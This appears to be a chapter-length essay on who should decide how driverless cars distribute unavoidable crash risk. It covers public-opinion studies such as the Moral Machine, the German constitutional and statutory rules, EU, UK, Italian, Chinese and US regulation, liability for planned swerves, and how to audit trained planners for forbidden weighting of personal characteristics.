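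People were more willing to accept a machine that only gave advice. Of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that most participants in interviews about who should receive a donated kidney also wanted a human to make the final decision, although it cites only six of them on this point. Doctors usually have time to consider a computer's advice, but nobody has time to do so in the half-second before a car reaches a cyclist.

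A better record also helped if people could compare it with a human's. When the doctor and the computer both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95 per cent of the time, 72 per cent chose it, though more than a quarter still preferred a doctor who failed five times as often. In another version, each participant rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. The computer with the 95 per cent record received an average rating of 2.63, and the doctor with the 75 per cent record received 2.94. This may help explain attitudes to driverless cars, because people usually hear about a robotaxi's crash without hearing how often human drivers crash on the same streets.

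The comparison also suggests that much of the aversion depends on results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asks people whether they agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It counts agreement as opposition on principle, rather than opposition that depends on how many civilians a weapon would harm. But someone who switches to the computer once it has the better record does not hold that principle very firmly, even if they would agree with it in a survey.

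No direct replication of the nine studies appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* by Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), who distinguish making a moral decision from applying one. They asked 302 Americans whether a human or an AI would more ethically oversee labour standards at a clothing company. On a scale where 100 fully favoured the AI, the average was 34 when the overseer had to define the standards and 47 when the company had already adopted them. Participants often said that an AI would have no selfish motive to bend the rules.

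This suggests that people might accept a car more readily if they thought of it as applying a rule that humans had chosen. But even the higher average slightly favoured the human, and refusing to buy from a bad supplier is very different from steering towards a cyclist. Bigman and Gray tested only decisions with moral stakes, so some of the aversion they measured may be a general dislike of letting machines make decisions.

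### The Moral Machine

In the largest study of what people want driverless cars to do, researchers assumed that the cars would decide. In June 2016 they launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed. One group would die if the car stayed on course, and another would die if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 dilemmas. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

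Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters such as a baby, an athlete, a homeless person and a dog. The website randomly varied the nine factors on which Takemoto later tested language models: the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and status, whether they were humans or pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

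Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for elderly ones, so respondents saved the young roughly three times out of four. They had a moderate preference for sparing people crossing legally, and weaker but clear preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. Their weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Awad and colleagues thought these two might be too weak to matter for policy.

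The planner in the car on the city street has to decide whether to swerve and how much the passenger's safety counts, so those two factors are among the most relevant. The game had no cyclists, and each character's death or survival was certain. The preference for saving more people therefore does not settle whether a planner should minimise total risk or protect whoever is in most danger.

Preferences also varied between countries, which fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" one that included Latin America. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores on a scale from 0, for the country with the weakest preference, to 1, for the strongest. For saving more people, the United States scores 0.68,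 Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Because the scale only compares countries, Japanese respondents may still have favoured the larger group.

People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The Munich planner can give less weight to the risk to people who helped create the danger. Such a rule might seem fairer in Munich than in a city where crossings are few and drivers ignore them.

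Visitors chose to take part, so even millions of them may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word. They describe the visitors as probably similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who will use driverless cars first, but the cars will also affect pedestrians who never visit such a website.

### What if people can choose equal treatment?

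The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore someone's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this made people look more discriminatory than they are. They put the questions one at a time to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose, for example, between a car that killed men to save women and one that did the reverse, and 87.7 per cent chose to save the women. The other half could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9 per cent did.

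Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had contributed to the support for equal treatment. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Awad's team pointed out that one could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring sex was still 92.6 per cent, but the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On lawfulness, equal treatment had been the most common answer, whereas with the new wording 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

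Awad's team also had unpublished data from the original website. After finishing their dilemmas, some visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who did this, the preferences for saving humans, more people, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. The most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment, although the same visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas.

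The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, so someone who had mostly saved children began with the slider already set towards children. People tend to stay near a starting point, and may not want to contradict their earlier choices. More than 99 per cent moved at least one slider, which shows that they were paying attention, but the starting positions could still have influenced their answers.

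Bigman and Gray showed that a forced choice cannot establish that people want cars to discriminate. Someone who must choose between saving women and saving men may pick the women yet think that sex should not count. Awad and colleagues showed that the size of the majority for equal treatment depends on the wording, and that people still prefer to save more people when the method changes. Whether to save more people was also the only question in Bigman and Gray's first study on which equal treatment was not the most common answer. The two teams now largely agree on sex, fitness and status.

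Whether cars should consider age is still in dispute. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider responses clearly favoured the young. The answer matters in Germany, where an official ethics commission said in 2017 that cars must not weigh personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car following such a rule kills a child to spare an adult.

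Engineers can satisfy a wish for equality simply by not giving the planner a person's age or sex, and the Munich planner already works this way. In one of Bigman and Gray's follow-up studies, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only things like the number of people and whether it had to swerve.

### Would people ride in a car that might sacrifice them?

People can approve of a rule and still not want it in their own car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) showed this with six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and averaged 23 per cent when it would save only one.

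The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine riding with another person, such as a family member. Participants still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral, but they typically put their likelihood of buying a car that would do so at 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several programs. The one that sacrificed its passenger to save ten people typically received 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

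Gogoll and Müller worried about this pattern when they argued for one compulsory setting, but the surveys suggest that the public would resist one. Even when the sacrifice would save ten pedestrians, average support for enforcing it by law was below the middle of the scale. When 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a car, the typical rating was 59 if the government did not regulate such choices and 21 if it did. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might lead to more deaths overall, because it could delay the adoption of cars that prevent many ordinary crashes.

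There are reasons to doubt the size of that effect. Participants had just read a vivid story in which the car killed them or their child, an event so rare that it would barely change the risk of any real journey. In 2015 hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and the researchers warned that opinions might change. Most of the driverless cars people can now use are taxis. Someone ordering a ride sees a price and a waiting time, and no company tells them how its planning software weighs their risk against a pedestrian's. Passengers might object if they found out, but they would be comparing that taxi with a bus or another taxi rather than choosing a program for the family car.

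### Do people judge machines and humans differently?

People may also think an action is wrong when a driver takes it but not when a car does. Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* describes a 2015 experiment in which a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train carrying four miners. Either can divert the train, but doing so will kill one other miner. When the repairman diverted it, 49 per cent of participants called this morally wrong, compared with 13 per cent when the robot did. Doing nothing was wrong according to 15 per cent for the repairman and 30 per cent for the robot.

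Scheutz and Malle changed the story so that hitting the lone miner slowed the train. The one death was now the means of saving the four, as in Kamm's example of toppling a man off a bridge. Among 199 new participants, the difference between judgments of the man and the robot disappeared. Overall, 36 per cent thought it wrong to divert the train and 16 per cent thought it wrong not to. The researchers accept that the first story was slightly ambiguous and that the second put more emphasis on saving lives, so the change in the victim's role may not fully explain why the results differed.

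The first version is the closer match to a car that swerves towards a cyclist, because the car does not use the cyclist to save anyone. If its result carries over to roads, people might forgive a human driver who froze at the wheel but object to a self-driving car that stayed in its lane. In a later paper, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three more studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action.

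People seem to want machines to consider who is at fault as well as how many lives can be saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in all, about rescuing people after an accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. Responses to the Moral Machine's sliders and to Bigman and Gray's reworded question also favoured protecting people who follow the rules. Apart from favouring the young, giving less weight to the risk faced by those who created the danger seems to have more public support than any other way a planner might treat people unequally. But participants in these studies knew who was at fault, which a car often cannot determine.

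The evidence on blame is thinner and mixed. In the 2015 mine experiment, participants rated the repairman's blame for diverting the train at 60 out of 100 and the robot's at 40. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports that participants saw less moral agency in an AI than in a human driver, and attributes this to a belief that an AI can only do what it was programmed to do. The researchers expect this to make people condemn the AI more strongly, but it is as plausible that people would blame the programmers.

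When people see more of a mind in an AI, they may hold it more responsible and the company behind it less responsible. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports both effects in an experiment with about 100 participants, but both were small and would have missed the usual threshold for significance under a stricter, two-sided test. If the effects are real, a taxi company could deflect some blame by giving its self-driving cars names and friendly voices.

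No one in these experiments was asked to divide blame between a driver and a supervised driving system. The Florida jury in George McGee's case did this, after hearing evidence that survey participants never see. But one jury's verdict on one crash is weak evidence of how the public would divide blame in general.

### Should the majority decide whom to endanger?

If good surveys showed that most people in a city wanted cars to protect pedestrians first, the city's government would have a practical reason to pay attention. Awad and colleagues argue that people who reject a car's rules may refuse to buy it or to tolerate it on their roads, and then its safety benefits are lost. But the survey results would not make the rule fair, and Awad and colleagues themselves write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy".

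A stronger argument is that somebody has to choose the weights, and engineers have no special right to do it. The public owns the streets and bears the risk. Elected governments already set speed limits, which also determine roughly how many people die and who they are. If people may decide speed limits by voting, they should arguably be able to decide the weights that way too.

The argument works best when a rule exposes everyone to much the same danger. If one resident in twenty cycles, the other nineteen could make themselves slightly safer by voting for cars that swerve towards cyclists. Everybody would have a vote, but the cyclists could reasonably complain that the majority had made itself safer by putting them in more danger. Bigman and Gray make a similar point by asking what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. A majority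 might well have shown a bias, and hardly anyone would think that cars should adopt it. The same goes for the preference for executives over homeless people, which did appear in the original data.

There may also be no majority view to follow. This could happen in a city with equal numbers of pedestrians, cyclists and taxi passengers if each group's last choice is the path that endangers it most.

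| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Swerve left | Swerve right | Brake in lane |
| Cyclists | Swerve right | Brake in lane | Swerve left |
| Passengers | Brake in lane | Swerve left | Swerve right |

Two of the three groups prefer swerving left to swerving right, and two prefer swerving right to braking, but two also prefer braking to swerving left. Whichever option the city chose, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. It means the result can depend on the order in which the groups vote on the options.

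Researchers can choose a method of combining preferences that always gives an answer, but they then have to defend the choice of method too. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses Moral Machine data to simulate elections in which 137 countries vote on 100 possible policies. In one version, a country approves a policy if it agrees with the policy on more than half of the dilemmas on which it has a strong opinion. A country could therefore count as approving a policy that it strongly opposed in 49 per cent of those cases. Treating each country as one voter also hides the people in it who disagreed, and a cyclist has hardly consented to a swerve because her country's average respondent approved of most of the policy behind it.

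How people reached their opinions also matters. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured high-status characters while clicking through dilemmas, but most set the slider to equality when they considered status directly. The second answer has a better claim to guide policy because they gave it while considering the principle itself. Awad and colleagues hoped their results would lead governments to hold inclusive public consultations, where people could also hear from those a rule would endanger.

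The same applies to the aversion to letting machines decide at all. If most of a city's residents dislike the idea, the city has good reason to consult them before driverless cars arrive. But some pedestrians will die if humans keep driving, and most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the computer once they could see that it failed much less often than the doctor. A vote would carry more authority if voters had first seen the safety records of human drivers and driverless cars, including harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

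## What does the law let machines decide?

Constitutions and statutes limit what a majority may do to the people it endangers, so voters cannot choose whatever rule they like for a car. Germany has set out those limits in the most detail. Its rules for driverless cars draw on a court case about hijacked airliners, in which humans would have made every decision.

### Germany's airliner ruling

In 2005 Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if somebody was about to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this provision a year later. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), gives the first reason, which is that the federal parliament had no power to pass such a rule. The court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* also relies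 on the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, which is the reason that matters for cars.

The judges held that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as "mere objects", because they would be "killed as a means to save others". They rejected the idea that people consent to this by boarding a plane, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction". The passengers would probably die soon anyway, but the judges said the constitution protects a life however little of it remains. The state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means. Associations of pilots and cabin crew added that a minister would have to give the order within minutes and on very uncertain information. The court did allow the state to shoot down an unmanned plane, or one carrying only the attackers, since they created the danger and can end it by turning back.

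The court's idea of using somebody as a means is broader than the one in trolley cases. Shooting down the plane would have worked just as well with no passengers on board, so by the vanishing test that Thomson considered, shooting it down doesn't use them. The court objected to the state deciding, without consulting them, that they would die, whether or not their deaths contributed anything. A similar objection could apply to a swerve towards a cyclist, even though hitting the cyclist helps nobody.

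The judges ruled only on what a statute may authorise in advance, and left open whether a pilot who shot down such a plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. Programming software for emergencies also means authorising an action in advance, so the ruling was an obvious starting point when Germany considered driverless cars.

### Counting people without weighing them

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people to draw up ethical rules for self-driving cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the constitutional court, was the chairman, and the members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) contains 20 rules, three of which deal with accidents that a car can no longer avoid.

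Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. Under Rule 8, nobody can program a response to a true dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. A human driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully under German law but might not be culpable. A court can reach that verdict after considering everything that happened, but engineers cannot turn it into a general instruction.

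Rule 9 strictly forbids distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It adds: "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another." Yet the next sentence allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." These statements look contradictory, and the commission's explanation depends on what information the software has and when people program it.

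A ban on weighing personal features doesn't rule out counting people, because software can count them without knowing anything about them. A planner that tries to injure one person rather than two gives each person equal weight. Giving an 80-year-old half the weight of a child, however, would rank people by worth in advance.

Counting lives still seems to conflict with the airliner ruling, because the state may not kill a hundred passengers to save a thousand people on the ground. The commission answers that the minister who gives the order knows which people will die, whereas a programmer does not. Until the accident happens, a general rule that makes everyone safer is also in the interests of its eventual victims. The commission compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

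This justification holds only if the programming reduces the risk "to every single road user in equal measure". Suppose a rule for emergencies cut a pedestrian's yearly chance of being killed from 10 in a million to 6, and a cyclist's from 10 to 9. Everyone would be safer, but not equally, so the rule would fail this condition. Vaccination would fail it too, because it protects some people much more than others. It seems more sensible to require only that nobody's risk goes up.

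The Ethics Commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. Under its rules, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The cyclist on the city street would be in danger only if the car steered left, so the rules seem to favour braking. They are less clear when everyone is already in danger and the car can only affect how many survive. The members thought it reasonable to save as many as possible in such a case, but they could not agree and recommended further study.

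### The 2021 statute

Germany then put part of this into law. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must apply "no further weighting" based on personal characteristics. The government's explanatory notes give the same examples of these characteristics as the commission: age, sex, and physical or mental constitution.

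Parliament passed the bill with some changes on 20 May 2021 (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The clause on personal characteristics is still in force. It doesn't mention the number of people harmed, so lawmakers adopted the commission's ban on personal distinctions but left out its ban on offsetting victims and its permission to reduce injuries. A planner that minimises total risk and one that protects whoever is in most danger could both comply.

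The law lets the machine decide, and in one situation requires it to override a person. A human "technical supervisor" watches each car remotely, can switch the system off at any time, and can suggest a manoeuvre when the car is stuck. The car must check that manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

So far the statute has been little used. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the Bundestag's research service, reports that no vehicle in Germany had a regular Level 4 operating permit in late April 2026. Driverless cars and buses there were still running as trials.

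### European and UN rules

The EU approves driverless cars under a 2022 regulation. It is much like the German statute in barring the system from weighting people by their personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, but it goes further. The car may not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than those of people inside, and it should consider how vulnerable the road users involved are. A passenger therefore could not lawfully set an "ethical knob" to put her own life first.

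The regulation's test requirements, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, are more concrete. They specify how much warning a car needs before it must be able to avoid someone who suddenly enters its path. For most cars, the figures in the regulation correspond to this formula, with the speed in metres per second and the time in seconds:

time = speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.25

The 6 is the assumed deceleration in metres per second squared, and the 0.25 allows time for the brakes to respond. At 50 km/h, the formula gives 1.41 seconds, or just under 20 metres. The pedestrian on the city street is 12 metres away, which gives the car 0.86 seconds, so this requirement does not oblige it to avoid the collision. A separate clause requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid any pedestrian in plain view who is crossing at 5 km/h or less. If the pedestrian had been visibly walking towards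 the kerb, a regulator could argue that the car should have slowed down before the pedestrian reached it.

Some collisions remain unavoidable under these rules. If something hid the pedestrian, the car need only slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. If a pedestrian crosses too fast for the car to avoid them, the car may try to soften the collision instead of avoiding it, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes the occupants and "the other road users" safer. The clause's example is "prioritising braking over an alternative manoeuvre", which is close to Davnall's advice to brake in a straight line. The clause does not specify whether each of the other road users must be safer, which would protect the cyclist, or only all of them taken together, which would allow the car to minimise total risk.

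The suggested overall target, given in a footnote, is one death per ten million hours of operation. For a fleet averaging 30 km/h, that would be about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly half the rate for human drivers in the United States. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it.

The EU still limits most driverless models to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted the limit in March 2026, but only for cars that park themselves, and did not change the clause on personal characteristics. The EU's AI Act adds little because it leaves the technical requirements for cars mostly to vehicle law.

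The United Nations also sets vehicle rules, which many countries adopt. In January 2026, one of its working parties approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the UN's main forum on vehicle rules, which planned to vote in June. The draft is mainly about how a manufacturer must prove that its system is safe. The manufacturer has to present a structured safety argument, submit to audits and tests, and keep reporting on its cars once they are on the road.

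### Britain, Italy, China and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles designed to make approved vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

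The British standard does not settle what the car on the city street should do. A careful and competent driver might brake or swerve, and a court would probably excuse either choice because the driver had less than a second to think. The Act contains no clause on weighing one life against another. It is much clearer about responsibility for the driving, which falls on each approved vehicle's "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drove itself. Giving regulators false or misleading safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

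Italy may take almost the opposite approach. On 13 October 2026 its government approved a draft reform of the highway code that recognises automated vehicles for the first time. Giornale di Brescia's *Se il volante passa all'intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?* reports that the draft creates a human "controllore" (controller), who must step in during emergencies and is responsible for the car even while it drives itself. Columnist Marco Tedoldi points out that deciding who answers for a crash does not settle who may choose the machine's principles beforehand. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection to blaming users applies here too, since a controller with less than a second to intervene would take the blame without real control.

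China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research on driving automation in July 2025. The ministry asks developers to put people and safety first, but a victim could not rely on the guidelines as they could on a statute. Chen and colleagues describe China's approach as more top-down than that of other countries, with designated pilot zones. Binding rules on who pays after a crash have come partly from cities, including Shenzhen in 2022.

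The United States has no national rule on how a driverless car should distribute risk among people. Federal law covers the design and safety of vehicles, while the states decide who may drive and how. In voluntary guidance issued in 2016, the federal road safety regulator asked companies to explain how their cars would handle ethical conflicts, such as one between the safety of passengers and that of other people. It dropped the topic from its guidance a year later. The regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect, but it can do so without taking a position on such conflicts.

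The states have focused on who counts as the driver. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. California police used to have nobody to ticket when they stopped an empty car, but since July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### Who pays when the car worked as designed?

If the car on the city street swerves as its makers intended and injures the cyclist, German law lets her claim compensation from the car's keeper, usually the company that runs it, without proving that anyone was at fault. The keeper avoids liability only in cases of force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that technical defects and errors by the automated system do not normally count, because they belong to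 the ordinary danger of running a car. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, and the limit for injuries is €10 million, double the usual amount. The technical supervisor has to pay only if they were negligent.

For the cyclist, then, it hardly matters whether a malfunction or a decision caused her injuries. But the insurer can recover its money from the manufacturer only by showing that the car was defective. Insurers find this difficult because the software is complex and they have limited access to its data.

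A new EU directive on product liability should help them, and will also help victims who sue a manufacturer directly. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. The directive classifies software as a product, which settles a long dispute. A court may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove and the evidence makes it likely. It may also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

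Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A burst brake line clearly fails this test, but the planned swerve is a harder case. The manufacturer could argue that the car followed an approved rule that makes the streets safer overall. The cyclist could reply that people riding lawfully in their own lane are entitled to expect that no car will be programmed to steer at them. If a court agreed with her, the rule itself would be the defect.

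The Ethics Commission classified any killing by a driverless car as a wrong, but compared the manufacturer to the maker of an airbag that inflates when it should not and kills someone. The maker is not liable if it took every precaution that people could reasonably expect. The commission also thought that manufacturers should keep monitoring and improving the cars they have already sold.

Britain protects victims in much the same way as Germany. Under a 2018 law, if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a fully driverless car pays and can claim the money back from the manufacturer if the car was defective. An American cyclist is usually in a weaker position, because in most states she would have to prove that somebody was negligent or that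 the product was defective. If the car worked as designed, she would have to challenge the design itself.

### The laws compared

| | May the machine choose? | What may it take into account? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, in approved areas, if a human can switch it off | Human life comes before property; no personal characteristics | Keeper and insurer pay; the manufacturer is liable for defects |
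| EU vehicle approval | Yes, once regulators approve the system | No personal characteristics; passengers' lives do not come first | The manufacturer must comply; national law governs most claims |
| United Kingdom | Yes, once the government authorises the vehicle | No specific rule; must be at least as safe as careful, competent drivers | The authorised company answers for the driving; the insurer pays first |
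| United States | Yes, in states that allow it | No national rule | Depends on the state; victims usually need to prove negligence or a defect |

None of these laws reserves life-and-death choices for people. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons still disagree about whether a machine may select a human target at all, but road lawmakers now focus mostly on the conditions under which a machine may make such choices. The German and EU bans on using personal characteristics rule out the choices most people would find most offensive. They still allow the planner's main choice, between the pedestrian and the cyclist, because it can be made without using anyone's age.

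### Can anyone check what a trained network weighs?

An inspector could check whether a planner like the Munich one obeys the ban on using personal characteristics by reading its code. A planner trained end to end has no explicit weights to read. Because it works from camera images in which children look different from adults, it may have learned to treat them differently.

Under the Bundesregierung's bill, German approval begins with the manufacturer's binding declaration to the vehicle authority that its car meets the technical requirements, including this one. The bill also requires the keeper to store data whenever the car has an accident, comes close to one or swerves unexpectedly. The data include the car's position, speed, acceleration and software version, but not the paths the planner rejected or how it scored them, so these records alone could not show that the car had favoured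 one person over another.

Testers could look for favouritism by running the network through pairs of simulated emergencies that are identical except that a child in one is an adult in the other. Small differences would take many runs to find. If the car steered towards the adult in 52 per cent of cases and towards the child in 48 per cent, chance alone could easily explain the gap after 100 runs of each version, but almost certainly not after 10,000. The commission proposed that a neutral body keep a shared catalogue of traffic scenarios, which would suit this kind of test as long as companies could not train their networks on the same scenarios.

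A difference would not prove that the network gave more weight to the child's life. Children are smaller, move differently and are more likely to run into the road, so a careful driver gives them more room. EU rules for self-parking cars even call for special attention to avoiding children and prams. Testers could make the simulated child walk exactly like the adult, but the network might still predict that the child would move suddenly. The test would then measure that prediction together with any priority given to the child's life, and only the priority is illegal.

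A network can also put some people in more danger than others, even if the car's planner gives equal weight to everyone it detects. Chen and colleagues cite research that found differences by race or gender in how well software detects pedestrians. If a car detects some people later than others, it will brake later for them.

Whether that breaks the law may depend on the meaning of "provide for" in the German and EU clauses, which bar a system from providing for weighting by personal characteristics. If the phrase covers only what engineers built in on purpose, an end-to-end planner complies almost automatically, because nobody chose its weights. If it covers whatever the finished system does, the manufacturer would have to test for unintended differences in treatment and remove those it could not justify. The second reading protects pedestrians much better, since a car that has learned to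 favour some people is as dangerous to the rest as one programmed to do so.
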